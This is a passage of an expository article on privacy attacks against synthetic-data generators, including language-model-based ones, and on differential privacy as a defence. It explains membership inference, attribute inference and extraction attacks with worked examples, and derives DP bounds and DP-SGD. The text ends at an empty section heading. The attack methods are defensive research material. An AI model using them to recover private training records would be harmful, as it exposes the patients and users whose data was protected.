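# Differential privacy and other mitigations for memorisation in generative models of sensitive tables and network traffic

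## What these models memorise and how leakage is measured

Synthetic data are artificial records produced by a statistical model fitted to real ones. Hospitals, banks and network operators use them to share data that behave like their own without releasing the originals. However, a generative model can memorise particular training records, storing details that population patterns do not explain and reproducing them in its output. Differential privacy (DP), the best-known countermeasure, uses random noise to limit how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output. Other methods alter the training data, the training procedure or the finished output. Comparing these methods requires some agreement on what can leak and how to measure it.

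### Patient tables and traffic logs

Sensitive tables usually have one row per person. Here is an invented one from a hospital:

| Row | Age | Sex | Area | Diagnosis | Bill ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | F | K1A | Asthma | 212.40 |
| 2 | 36 | F | K1A | Asthma | 198.75 |
| 3 | 35 | M | K1B | Asthma | 205.10 |
| 4 | 71 | M | K2C | Type 2 diabetes | 1,310.00 |
| 5 | 89 | F | K7X | Interstitial nephropathy | 48,213.67 |

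No row carries a name, but anyone who knows that an 89-year-old woman from K7X was in hospital can pick out row 5 and read the rest of her record. Age, sex and area are quasi-identifiers here, facts an outsider may already know, while diagnosis and bill are the sensitive fields. The distinction is not fixed. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025), which reports the votes of thirteen privacy experts, gives diagnosis as an example. Acquaintances may well know about someone's obesity or diabetes, but interstitial nephropathy may be an unfamiliar term even to the patient.

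Network traffic looks different. In this invented log each line is one packet:

| Line | Time (s) | From (address:port) | To (address:port) | Protocol | Bytes | TTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 192.0.2.14:51544 | 203.0.113.9:443 | TCP | 583 | 64 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 203.0.113.9:443 | 192.0.2.14:51544 | TCP | 1,500 | 57 |
| 3 | 0.310 | 192.0.2.77:40022 | 198.51.100.5:53 | UDP | 74 | 128 |
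| 4 | 0.315 | 192.0.2.14:51544 | 203.0.113.9:443 | TCP | 52 | 64 |

Lines 1, 2 and 4 form a flow, which is the set of packets that two endpoints exchange under one protocol and pair of ports. The device at 192.0.2.14 is a source, and it may produce thousands of flows in a day. Its IP address can lead to a person, as can its MAC address, a hardware identifier that a fuller log would include. The TTL ("time to live"), a counter that routers lower as they pass a packet on, hints at the device's operating system because different systems start it at different values. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic*, add that packet sizes and timing can reveal which websites a user visits, and that the pattern of connections between devices exposes an organisation's critical servers.

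### How the generators work

*Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) divides table generators into those based on marginals and those based on neural networks. A marginal is a table of counts over one or a few columns, such as age group by diagnosis. A marginal-based generator chooses a set of these tables and fills in the counts, adding noise if the release is to satisfy DP. It then fits a joint distribution that agrees with the counts and samples rows from it.

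A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into rows, and the discriminator classifies rows as real or generated. CTGAN is the usual version for tables. A variational autoencoder compresses each row into a short vector and learns to rebuild the row from it. Decoding a random vector then produces a new row. TVAE applies this method to tables.

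Diffusion models add noise to real records step by step and train a network to undo the steps. The network can then produce new records from pure noise. TabDDPM adds noise to each column separately, using Gaussian noise for numerical columns and randomly switching the category in categorical ones. TabSyn first uses a variational autoencoder to turn all the columns into one continuous vector, then runs the diffusion on that vector.

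Language models generate a row as text, token by token. GReaT fine-tunes a pretrained language model on rows written as text. With a larger model, practitioners can skip the fine-tuning, put a few dozen real rows in the prompt and ask for more like them. The rows in the prompt are then the ones at risk of leaking.

Traffic generators use the same kinds of models. *Understanding Privacy and Quality Tradeoffs in Synthetic Network Data* (Chu, MacMillan and colleagues, 2026) divides them into traffic-attribute generators, which output a table of header fields or flow statistics, and raw packet generators, which output a complete packet capture. NetShare, a GAN, is a traffic-attribute generator. NetDiffusion converts packet headers into images, bit by bit, and fine-tunes an image diffusion model on them. TrafficLLM is a transformer that generates headers as hexadecimal digits. NetSSM is a state-space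 model that generates them as bytes. It updates a hidden state with each token and can produce a whole capture with many interleaved flows.

### Membership, content and population patterns

If the hospital publishes synthetic rows, an outsider might work out from them that the 89-year-old was among the patients in the training set. An attempt to do this is called a membership inference attack. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the stock example, in which an insurer checks an applicant against a hospital's synthetic cancer dataset.

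The outsider might also learn what the record contained. Using the release and the woman's age, sex and area to guess her diagnosis is attribute inference. Data extraction is the verbatim recovery of training content from a model's output. Traditional disclosure control also dealt with the risk of linking a record to a named individual, but *RAPID* (2026) notes that this risk is typically low for fully synthetic rows because they do not represent particular people.

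The outsider might instead learn something that is true of similar people in general. If the synthetic patients from K1A in their thirties mostly have asthma, the outsider will guess that a 35-year-old neighbour who has never been to the hospital has asthma too, and may well be right. The data leaked nothing about the neighbour because it contained nothing about them. Such patterns are the reason for publishing data, and a mitigation that removed them would make the release useless.

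Attack results are easy to misread without this distinction. If an attacker guesses a diagnosis correctly 72% of the time for people in the data and 70% of the time for comparable people outside it, membership contributed two percentage points. The panel of Pilgram and colleagues endorsed this comparison with non-members and agreed that attribute disclosure is meaningful only for people in the dataset. It also wanted the absolute level of attack performance taken into account. An AUC (a score on which 0.5 is guessing) of 0.4 for members against 0.1 for non-members is a wide gap, but both scores are worse than guessing.

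Some leakage about individuals remains after the subtraction. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) designed its attack so that population knowledge alone could not succeed, and the attack still determined individuals' secret attributes. *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* (2026) points out that when a dataset covers an entire population, there is nobody outside it to compare with, which limits the subtraction.

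Membership inference results depend on the population from which the attacker picks targets. Pilgram and colleagues simulated a training set of 1,000 people, randomly sampled from the 2,172 young people with HIV in Ottawa, where the total young population was 322,835. An attacker who picks targets from the 2,172 and calls every one a member is right 46% of the time, but already knows the diagnosis. An attacker who picks from all young people could learn the diagnosis, but the same guess is right only 0.3% of the time. Precision in the simulation was also far lower when targets came from the whole young population. Standard tests draw members and non-members from the same population, so they describe an attacker who already knows the diagnosis, unlike the insurer in the earlier example.

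Measuring leakage from traffic also requires deciding what counts as one record. Jin, Hè and Apostolaki (2025), in *Assessing User Privacy Leakage in Synthetic Packet Traces*, argue that the unit should be the source, because sensitive information is rarely contained in a single packet or flow and usually emerges from the behaviour of a user or server over many of them. Their attacker has some traffic from a source and tries to determine whether any traffic from that source was used in training, even if that particular sample was not. The choice of unit can reverse the conclusion about whether a generator leaks. An earlier flow-level test of the traffic generator DoppelGANger found that attacks performed close to guessing, while Jin and colleagues found user-level leakage from NetShare, which generalises DoppelGANger.

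### What the attacker holds

The weakest attacker, called no-box, has only the synthetic data. A black-box attacker can also query the model, either to draw more samples or to submit inputs and read back signals such as perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the loss and gradients on any record. The literature doesn't use these terms consistently. Ward and colleagues warn in *Synth-MIA* that several papers use "black-box" for attackers who have only the synthetic data.

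Attackers at every level may also have a reference dataset from the same population, which shows them what is normal. They may train shadow models on similar data with known membership, which gives them examples to learn from. Reference data for traffic are not hard to get. Jin and colleagues point out that a café or library can record the traffic of someone using its network and later look for it in an internet provider's synthetic release.

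A competition gives an idea of how much access to a model's weights helps an attacker. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on 71 participants who attacked diffusion models, each trained on 20,000 transaction records from a Czech bank. With the weights, the winning team identified 46% of members while wrongly flagging 10% of non-members. With only the synthetic data and a set of shadow models, it identified 25%. Random guessing would have identified 10%. For models of several linked tables, the figures were 35% and 23%. Most entries attacked TabDDPM, so the results give little indication of whether TabSyn is safer or merely less studied.

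Ward and colleagues think a realistic attacker has only the synthetic data and perhaps a reference set, because a publisher can withhold the model. This assumption fits a hospital that posts a file but not an organisation that shares its trained generator, so Chu and colleagues test traffic models against an attacker who has the weights.

Measured risk can fall when the attacker knows more fields of the target. Pilgram and colleagues took ten health datasets with 20 columns each and called a target a member if a synthetic row matched it on a chosen set of columns, trying every possible set. Average success fell as the number of columns grew, and even the attacker's best case dropped sharply once the match had to cover all 20. Many published evaluations match on every column and call this the worst case, but in these results some smaller sets of columns gave a higher risk.

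### The measures, with small numbers

A membership attack scores each record and classifies those above a threshold as training data. The simplest score is the negative distance from the record to the closest synthetic one. DOMIAS, a stronger attack, divides the density of synthetic records around the target by the density of reference records there, so a target scores high only if synthetic records are denser around it than expected from the population.

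AUC is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. If two members score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.1, the member has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

An average measure of attack success, such as AUC, can hide severe leakage about a few people. For example, an attack tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members might identify 50 of the members with certainty and guess at random on everyone else. Its AUC would be 0.525, which looks harmless because guessing alone gives 0.5. But if the threshold is set so that the attack wrongly flags only 1% of non-members, or ten people, it catches those 50 members and about ten more by luck. Its true positive rate is then about 6%, six times what guessing would give. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise relied on low false positive rates to find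 localised memorisation in fine-tuned table models.

These rates are evidence of memorisation only if the non-members resemble the members. In the MIDST competition, both came from the same bank data. Tran and colleagues took their non-members from two traffic types excluded from training, and fitted the attack using unseen recordings of the other types in place of members. An attack that only distinguished the included traffic types from the excluded ones would do well on this test. Their high membership scores may therefore reflect population-level patterns as much as memorisation of particular recordings.

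A low score from one attack is only weak evidence that a model doesn't leak its training data. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, ran eight attacks on nine generators and 57 datasets. The most successful attack had the highest AUC in only 16.2% of runs.

The extraction rate is the share of generated sequences that contain a verbatim run of training content. If 40 of 100 synthetic captures contain one, the rate is 0.40. The rate depends heavily on how long the run must be. Tran and colleagues require ten consecutive tokens, but a token is whatever unit the model writes, which is a byte for NetSSM and a hexadecimal digit for TrafficLLM. The threshold is therefore ten bytes for NetSSM and five for TrafficLLM, so their rates are not directly comparable. Even ten bytes is a short match. An Ethernet header opens with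 two six-byte MAC addresses, so one correct address and most of the other count as an extraction. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) also cautions that a failed extraction does not show that nothing was memorised.

For tables, where exact copies mean less, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data*, use a distance ratio. A synthetic row counts as memorised if its distance to the nearest training row is less than a third of its distance to the second-nearest. The distance is the gap over the numeric columns, rescaled to between 0 and 1, plus the number of categorical columns that differ, all divided by the total number of columns. For example, one synthetic row describes a woman of 88 from K7X with nephropathy and a bill of $48,200. Its categories all match row 5 of the hospital table and the numeric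 gap is perhaps 0.05, so the distance is 0.05 / 5 = 0.01. The next-nearest row differs in area and diagnosis and has a numeric gap near 1, so its distance is 3 / 5 = 0.6. The synthetic row counts as memorised because 0.01 is less than 0.2, a third of 0.6. A synthetic row for a 35-year-old woman from K1A with asthma and a bill of $205 does not count, because it is about equally close to rows 1 and 2.

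By this test, 80% of TabSyn's output was memorised on one dataset (Magic) and about 20% on another (Default). The test misses exact copies of training rows that appear twice, because the copy's distance to both rows is zero, and zero is not less than a third of zero. The variant in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) compares squared distances with "less than or equal to" and would catch these copies. Neither version checks how often the test would flag real records that were not in the training data.

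That check against a world without the record is what the strictest definition of memorisation asks for. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) restates it, after the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, for models that predict a label:

memorisation of a record = P(correct prediction, trained with it) − P(correct prediction, trained without it)

If a model labels a patient correctly with probability 0.9 when the patient is in the training set and 0.3 otherwise, the memorisation score is the difference, 0.6. Computing the score exactly requires retraining the model without each record in turn, which takes too much computation. The other measures are substitutes that require less.

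Coverage and confidence are suitable measures of leakage for identifiers such as IP addresses in network traffic. Coverage is the share of training identifiers that appear in the output, and confidence is the share of output identifiers that appear in the training data. If the training data contain 1,000 distinct IP addresses and the synthetic traffic contains 400, of which 350 are in the training data, coverage is 35% and confidence is 87.5%. Some matches are harmless, such as 192.168.0.1, which many home routers use and which therefore does not identify anyone.

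For other header fields, Tran and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. Suppose 70% of real packets have a TTL of 64 and 30% have 128, while the synthetic split is 60 to 40. Turning the real split into the synthetic one means moving 10% of packets from 64 to 128. With that gap scaled to 1, the distance is 0.1. They treat a small distance as leakage, because a fingerprinting attack can exploit accurate fields, but for addresses, ports and protocols they treat it as a sign of fidelity, meaning closeness to the real distributions. The distance alone cannot distinguish leakage from fidelity. It compares patterns across the whole dataset rather than individual records, so it measures privacy only where the patterns themselves are secret, as a company's network layout may be.

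### Why some records leak more than others

Rare records have few neighbours, so a model has little to average them with. Row 5 of the hospital table is the only evidence about patients in their late eighties from K7X, so a generator that reproduces that part of the data has to rely on it. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that, in both earlier theory and experiments, attacks succeed systematically more often on outliers and minorities. In *Achilles' Heels*, Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023) search for vulnerable records by measuring each record's distance to its closest neighbours. The experts on the Pilgram panel advise against testing only records preselected as vulnerable, since a record that looks ordinary can be more exposed.

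The effect is reversed for identifiers, where the common ones leak. Tran and colleagues found that source addresses appearing more than 1,000 times in the training data were much more likely to reappear in the output. Each such address always occupies the same position in the header. These addresses tend to belong to important servers and large clients.

Generators that write rows as text can leak long strings of digits from real rows. *When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this leakage with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. Suppose a synthetic patient is 41 and the patient in row 5 is 89, but both have the same area, diagnosis and bill of 48213.67. Their ages are 48 years apart, but their rows differ by only two characters as text. Attacks that compare columns numerically can miss the copied digits. On one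 dataset, with 128 real rows in the prompt, the edit-distance attack identified every one of them without error, while the numeric attacks failed. The model was TabPFN-v2, a transformer for tables rather than a text model, which suggests that models can copy values exactly even when they don't write digit by digit.

Over-training is the most general cause of memorisation. A diffusion model that fitted its training objective perfectly would output only training records, so any novelty in its output comes from an imperfect fit. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, tracked when memorisation began in models trained on small greyscale photographs of faces. Good images appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies of training images appeared later, after roughly 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps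 for a thousand images and 3 million for ten thousand. Training can safely stop between these two points, and the interval widens as the training set grows.

Memorisation in models of tables follows broadly the same pattern as in image models. Fang and colleagues found that it rose with training and then levelled off, and that it was worst when they cut the training set to 0.1% of its size. Results for network traffic are less consistent. More passes over the data increased extraction from both NetSSM and TrafficLLM, but doubling the amount of data made membership inference against NetSSM more successful. That contradicts the image results if the attack detects memorised captures, but it is less surprising if the attack detects familiar types of traffic, since a model trained on more examples of a type will learn that type better.

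## What differential privacy promises against an attacker

Each result so far comes from one attack, and a stronger attack might do better against the same model. Differential privacy limits how well any attack can do, including attacks nobody has invented yet, because it constrains the algorithm that produces the release.

### The definition

Let M be a randomised algorithm, such as one that trains a generator on a table and publishes synthetic rows. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

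Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. The bound applies in both directions, so it also limits how much less likely an outcome can become. An ε of 0.1 allows a factor of 1.1, an ε of 1 a factor of 2.7, and an ε of 10 a factor of about 22,000.

Suppose the hospital publishes its number of patients with interstitial nephropathy after adding Laplace noise, which is symmetric around zero. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so noise with a scale of 1/ε satisfies the definition with δ = 0. The true count is 1 with the 89-year-old woman in the data and 0 without her. At ε = 1, the published number exceeds 1 with probability 50% if she is in the data and 18.4% if she is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.72, the most the definition allows.

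Delta (δ) needs to be very small. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards institute NIST, describes an algorithm that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's record without noise. This algorithm can satisfy the definition if δ is larger than 1/n. For a hospital with 10,000 patients, δ should therefore be far below 0.0001.

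### The cap on membership inference

Any membership inference attack on a given record amounts to a rule about outputs: for some the attacker answers "member", and for the rest "non-member". Let E be the outputs that get the answer "member". If the record was in the training set, the probability of landing in E is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

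TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This step holds whatever the attacker's method, computing power or background knowledge. Applying the definition to the "non-member" answers gives a second inequality, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives a cap on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of members and non-members that the attack classifies correctly. When δ is zero, the cap is e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

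| Epsilon | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 4 | 55% | 98% |
| 10 | no useful cap | 99.995% |

The same reasoning applies when few of the attacker's targets are members. If δ is zero, an attack can multiply the odds that an accusation is right by at most e^ε. In the Ottawa example, an attacker who drew targets from all young people and called each one a member was right 0.3% of the time. An ε of 1 would limit that rate to about 0.8% for any attack, and an ε of 4 would limit it to about 14%.

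### Why attacks usually fall short of the cap

The cap must hold against an attacker who knows the algorithm and every record except the target's. Kulynych and Honkela (2026) call this attacker a strong adversary in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*. An outsider with a file of synthetic rows and some reference data knows far less. The cap must also hold for the most exposed record in the worst possible dataset, so it is the same for the 89-year-old with nephropathy as for a 35-year-old with asthma, although the second patient is much harder to detect. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) note in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that audits nearly reach the theoretical limit when the attacker can choose the entire training set, which is often pathological.

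Part of the gap comes from how people report the guarantee. Most algorithms satisfy a range of (ε, δ) pairs, and a single pair describes only one point in that range. Gomez and colleagues examined an image classifier trained with DP-SGD, a method that adds noise at each training step, at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. That pair alone implies that an attack with a 10% false positive rate might catch 99.95% of members, but the full analysis puts the limit at 61%.

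They propose reporting a different number, μ, from a variant known as Gaussian differential privacy. It says that detecting a record is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The cap becomes

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. By their conversion table, Gaussian noise with ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10 at δ = 0.00001 corresponds to μ = 0.27, 0.50, 0.92 and 2.00. The cap at 1% false positives is then 2.0%, 3.4%, 8.0% and 37%. So an epsilon of 4 is much less alarming if the noise is known to be Gaussian, and even an epsilon of 10 gives some protection.

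Gaussian noise protects less well against accusations made with very high confidence, because an occasional extreme output is strong evidence. Kulynych and Honkela calculate that at μ = 1, the true positive rate can be 9 times the false positive rate when the false positive rate is 1%, and 55 times when it is 0.001%. Under pure differential privacy (an ε guarantee with δ = 0), the ratio never exceeds e^ε. They suggest adapting advice about pure ε to Gaussian noise by dividing ε by five to get μ, so ε = 1 becomes μ = 0.2.

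Two epsilons are hard to compare if their deltas differ. Gomez and colleagues show that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This problem affects the literature on synthetic tables, where Cormode and colleagues report that most results are given as (ε, δ) pairs, though the proofs often use another variant of differential privacy.

### Repeated releases and post-processing

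Organisations rarely analyse a dataset only once. If two releases each allow a factor of e^ε, together they allow at most the product of the factors, so the epsilons add up. This property is called composition. In Near and Darais's example, ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each have a combined epsilon of 1. People therefore speak of a privacy budget, and each analysis uses up part of it.

Adding up the privacy losses of many small releases overstates the total, since the noise in one release partly masks what another reveals. In Gaussian differential privacy, the total μ is the square root of the sum of the squared μ values. Ten releases at μ = 0.1 therefore come to √10 × 0.1, or about 0.32, rather than 1. The difference is large for neural networks, whose training can involve thousands of noisy steps.

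Further computation on a differentially private output does not weaken the guarantee, as long as it does not use the original data again. This is because any outcome of the later computation corresponds to some set of outputs of M, and the definition already covers every such set. This property is called post-processing. If a hospital trains one generator at ε = 2, it can draw a million synthetic rows, publish the weights and let others train classifiers on the rows, and the guarantee stays at ε = 2. If it trains a second generator on the same patients at ε = 2, the total rises to ε = 4.

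A publisher can also adjust the synthetic data to fit known facts, for example by removing impossible combinations of age and diagnosis. But deleting synthetic rows that are too close to real patients' records requires using the real table again, so that step needs its own privacy analysis.

Composition covers only releases that carry a differential privacy guarantee. Near and Darais warn that if an organisation also publishes exact statistics from the same data, differential privacy does not reduce the risk from those statistics. It also does not help if someone steals the original table.

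### The unit of privacy

The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ by "one record", so the guarantee means little until a record is defined. Near and Darais consider this choice in many ways more important than epsilon. Their example is a coffee stand where one customer bought 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes sold in a month. If a record is a single sale, the guarantee hides whether the customer bought one latte more or less, but it gives no comparable assurance of hiding whether they bought fewer than 30 or more than 200.

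Extending the guarantee for one record to several records at once is known as group privacy. Suppose a person has 100 flows in a traffic log, each with a guarantee of ε = 0.1. Removing each flow in turn can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^0.1, so removing all 100 can change it by a factor of up to e^10. The person's guarantee is therefore only ε = 10, which is too weak to usefully limit an attack that looks for the person rather than for one flow. Actual leakage may be smaller, but the flow-level guarantee alone does not imply a tighter bound.

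Delta grows even faster, because each later step magnifies the delta from the earlier ones. Over this chain it increases by a factor of about 209,000. A delta of 10⁻⁵ per flow would exceed 1 for the person, and any algorithm satisfies the inequality when delta is that large. To keep the person's delta at 10⁻⁵, the delta per flow would have to be about 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

A data holder can avoid this by limiting how much each person contributes before training. If the log keeps at most 20 flows from each source, ε = 0.1 per flow gives ε = 2 per source. A low limit discards most of the traffic from busy devices, and raising it requires more noise. Limits that reset periodically give weaker protection. A daily limit can hide what someone did on Tuesday, but it does not equally protect the fact that they visit a particular website every day.

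Tables have the same problem. A patient with five admissions has five rows in a table of hospital stays, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per row becomes ε = 5 for the patient. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to synthetic data, advises making the user, or even a group or organisation, the unit of privacy. It acknowledges that this is sometimes impossible because the data holder cannot tell which records belong to the same user, and recommends that publishers document such compromises.

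Published traffic generators have not always met even the weaker, per-sample standard. Chu and colleagues point out that NetShare's developers reported results for only one privacy budget, ε = 24.24, and question whether it protects even an individual training sample. An ε that large allows one sample to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 34 billion. Some attacks test whether the training data contains any traffic from a given source, which a per-sample guarantee was not designed to hide.

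The meaning of ε also depends on whether the guarantee covers adding or removing one record, or replacing one record with another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε = 1 for adding or removing a record may be only ε = 2 for replacing one.

### Attribute inference and reconstruction

Membership is often less sensitive than what the record contains. The definition limits attribute inference too, by a similar argument. Imagine the attacker guessing the woman's diagnosis from a release that never included her record. The guess can only be as good as the attacker's other knowledge allows, and the probability of being right in this way is the baseline. Putting her record back can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, so

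success ≤ e^ε × baseline + δ

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) proves a more precise version that covers all three risks. Reconstruction here means producing a record within a chosen distance of the real one. In each case, the attack's success rate is at most the best true positive rate of a membership attack whose false positive rate equals the baseline.

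The membership figures therefore apply here too. At μ = 1, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, an attacker with a 1% chance of guessing a diagnosis could raise it to at most 9%. A 10% chance could rise to at most 39%, and a 50% chance to at most 84%. The largest possible gain from any starting chance is 38 percentage points.

Reconstructing a whole record is much harder because the attacker's baseline chance of guessing it is so low. If an attacker starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing every field of row 5, including the bill to the cent, an epsilon of 10 with δ at zero keeps the chance of success below about 1 in 45,000. The same epsilon gives almost no guarantee against membership inference. Kulynych and colleagues cite experiments in which values above 10 still prevented practical reconstruction attacks. But a large epsilon isn't safe in general, since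 a field with only two possible values has a high baseline.

Older ways of converting epsilon into risk were much more pessimistic. For the state-level tables of the 2020 US Census, with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a standard analysis implied that attribute inference could beat its baseline by more than 99 percentage points. The method of Kulynych and colleagues puts the maximum at 52 points. They also tested a language model that classified the sentiment of texts, using the tighter calculation to choose the noise while holding the permitted reconstruction risk constant. Accuracy rose from 52% to 70%, purely because less noise was needed.

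The result depends on the publisher choosing the baseline honestly. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a publisher could make the risk look small by assuming an attacker who knows implausibly little. When the attacker's knowledge is hard to predict, they suggest using the maximum gain over all baselines.

### Inference from population patterns

Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing correct conclusions about someone from population patterns, such as the frequency of asthma in K1A. One person's record hardly affects such a pattern, so the baseline in the previous formula has to include whatever the attacker could learn from everyone else's records. A reader who knew nothing about asthma in K1A beforehand may improve their guess by much more than the bound, even though the guarantee still holds.

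European regulators make a similar distinction. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026 for public consultation, set out three criteria for anonymous data. One of them, "No Inference", concerns conclusions that are specific to a person and rely on that person's data. Where nobody can trace how a conclusion arose, the board suggests producing the release again without the person's records. If the inference works equally well on both versions, it comes from the population at large. One of the board's examples is a bank that uses patterns in past loans to judge a new applicant who was never in the dataset.

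Differential privacy is defined by the same comparison, but it bounds every possible inference, whereas the regulator applies the comparison to a particular one. The concepts are close, but the board's test is whether an inference is precise and reliable enough to treat someone differently, and no single epsilon corresponds to that.

A pattern shared by many devices can itself be secret. If every device in a company contacts the same internal server, removing one device from the log leaves the pattern intact, so a guarantee for each device will not hide it. To hide it, the company would need a guarantee that treats all of its traffic as one unit.

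### Official advice on choosing and checking epsilon

Organisations already rely on these guarantees. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that the UK and Israeli governments have used differentially private synthetic data for census releases, and that half of the leading vendors reportedly offer such generators. The main official guide to judging their claims is NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published in final form in March 2025. NIST says the changes from the 2023 draft mostly make the wording more precise.

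The draft describes an epsilon of 1 or less as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments have used values between 1 and 20. Near and Darais caution that the upper end of that range does not always provide meaningful privacy, though this depends heavily on the situation. The caps above support their caution. Even an ideal attacker gains little at ε = 1, but at ε = 10 the protection depends on the type of noise and on what the attacker wants to find out.

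The draft suggests a δ of 10⁻⁵ in most cases when converting from another variant of differential privacy, and the same δ for both guarantees in any comparison. It recommends that publishers also report the original parameters so that others can redo the conversion. It advises starting with a guarantee for each user and relaxing it only after checking which harms the weaker guarantee would not prevent. With taxi data, for instance, a guarantee for each trip may still let an attacker work out where a passenger lives.

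Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final version, says in NIST's announcement that there is no simple answer to how much usefulness to give up for privacy, and that organisations have to decide each time. A hospital can work out mathematically what an epsilon of 2 permits, but it has to judge for itself whether to accept that.

A software bug can break the privacy guarantee even when the proof is correct, so NIST's draft strongly recommends well-tested libraries over custom code. *How to DP-fy Your Data* calls for empirical privacy testing before anyone uses or shares the synthetic data. If a generator is claimed to have ε = 2 with a negligible δ, the cap means that no attack should identify 20% of members at a 1% false positive rate. An attack that repeatedly does so suggests an error in the code, the privacy calculation or the test itself. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the guarantee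 holds, because most attacks would stay below the cap even if the true epsilon were several times larger.

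## Training neural generators with differential privacy

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, often millions of numbers, in many small steps. At each step, the training program measures the model's error (the loss) on a batch of records and computes the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each parameter. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. Ordinary training does not limit any one record's influence. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) notes that the usual optimisers, SGD and Adam, are not differentially private because one huge outlier can dominate an update. In the hospital table, the $48,213.67 bill might be such an outlier.

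*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) presents DP-SGD, a method that limits each record's influence at every training step. Adding noise to the finished parameters would be simpler, but there is usually no tight bound on how much one record can change them. According to the paper, noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) calls DP-SGD the standard technique for private deep learning.

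### One step of DP-SGD

1. Sample a batch. Every record enters with the same small probability, independently of the others.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ × C to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
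6. Divide by the expected batch size B to get a noisy average.
7. Move the parameters in the direction opposite to that average.
8. Record the privacy spent.

Steps 3 to 6 amount to

noisy average = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I)]

where gᵢ is the gradient of record i and ‖gᵢ‖ its length. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. Many ordinary training programs clip the average gradient to keep training stable, but that doesn't limit one record's share of the average. DP-SGD therefore needs a gradient for every record, which makes training slower. To protect patients rather than rows, the program would have to clip one combined gradient per patient.

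Suppose the clipping limit is 1, the batch size is 256 and the noise multiplier is 1. Adding or removing a record changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most 1, so it changes the average by at most 1/256. The noise in each coordinate of the average also has a standard deviation of 1/256, so this single noisy average satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1.

The total noise is much larger than the noise in any single parameter, because its length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, it is about √1,000,000 / 256, or 3.9. The averaged gradient has a length of at most 1, which it reaches only if the gradients of all 256 records point in exactly the same direction. Most of each update is therefore noise. Training can still work because the noise is spread over a million directions, with only about 0.004 along the direction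 of the gradient. The noise also changes at every step, so much of it cancels out.

A batch ten times larger would cut the total noise to 0.39, but each record would take part in ten times as many steps, which weakens privacy. More noise also makes the model worse. *DP-aware AdaLN-Zero* (2026) trained a diffusion model with noise multipliers from 0.03 to 0.2, and the final loss rose with the noise. The highest of these multipliers is a fifth of the one in the example above.

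### Adding up the privacy cost

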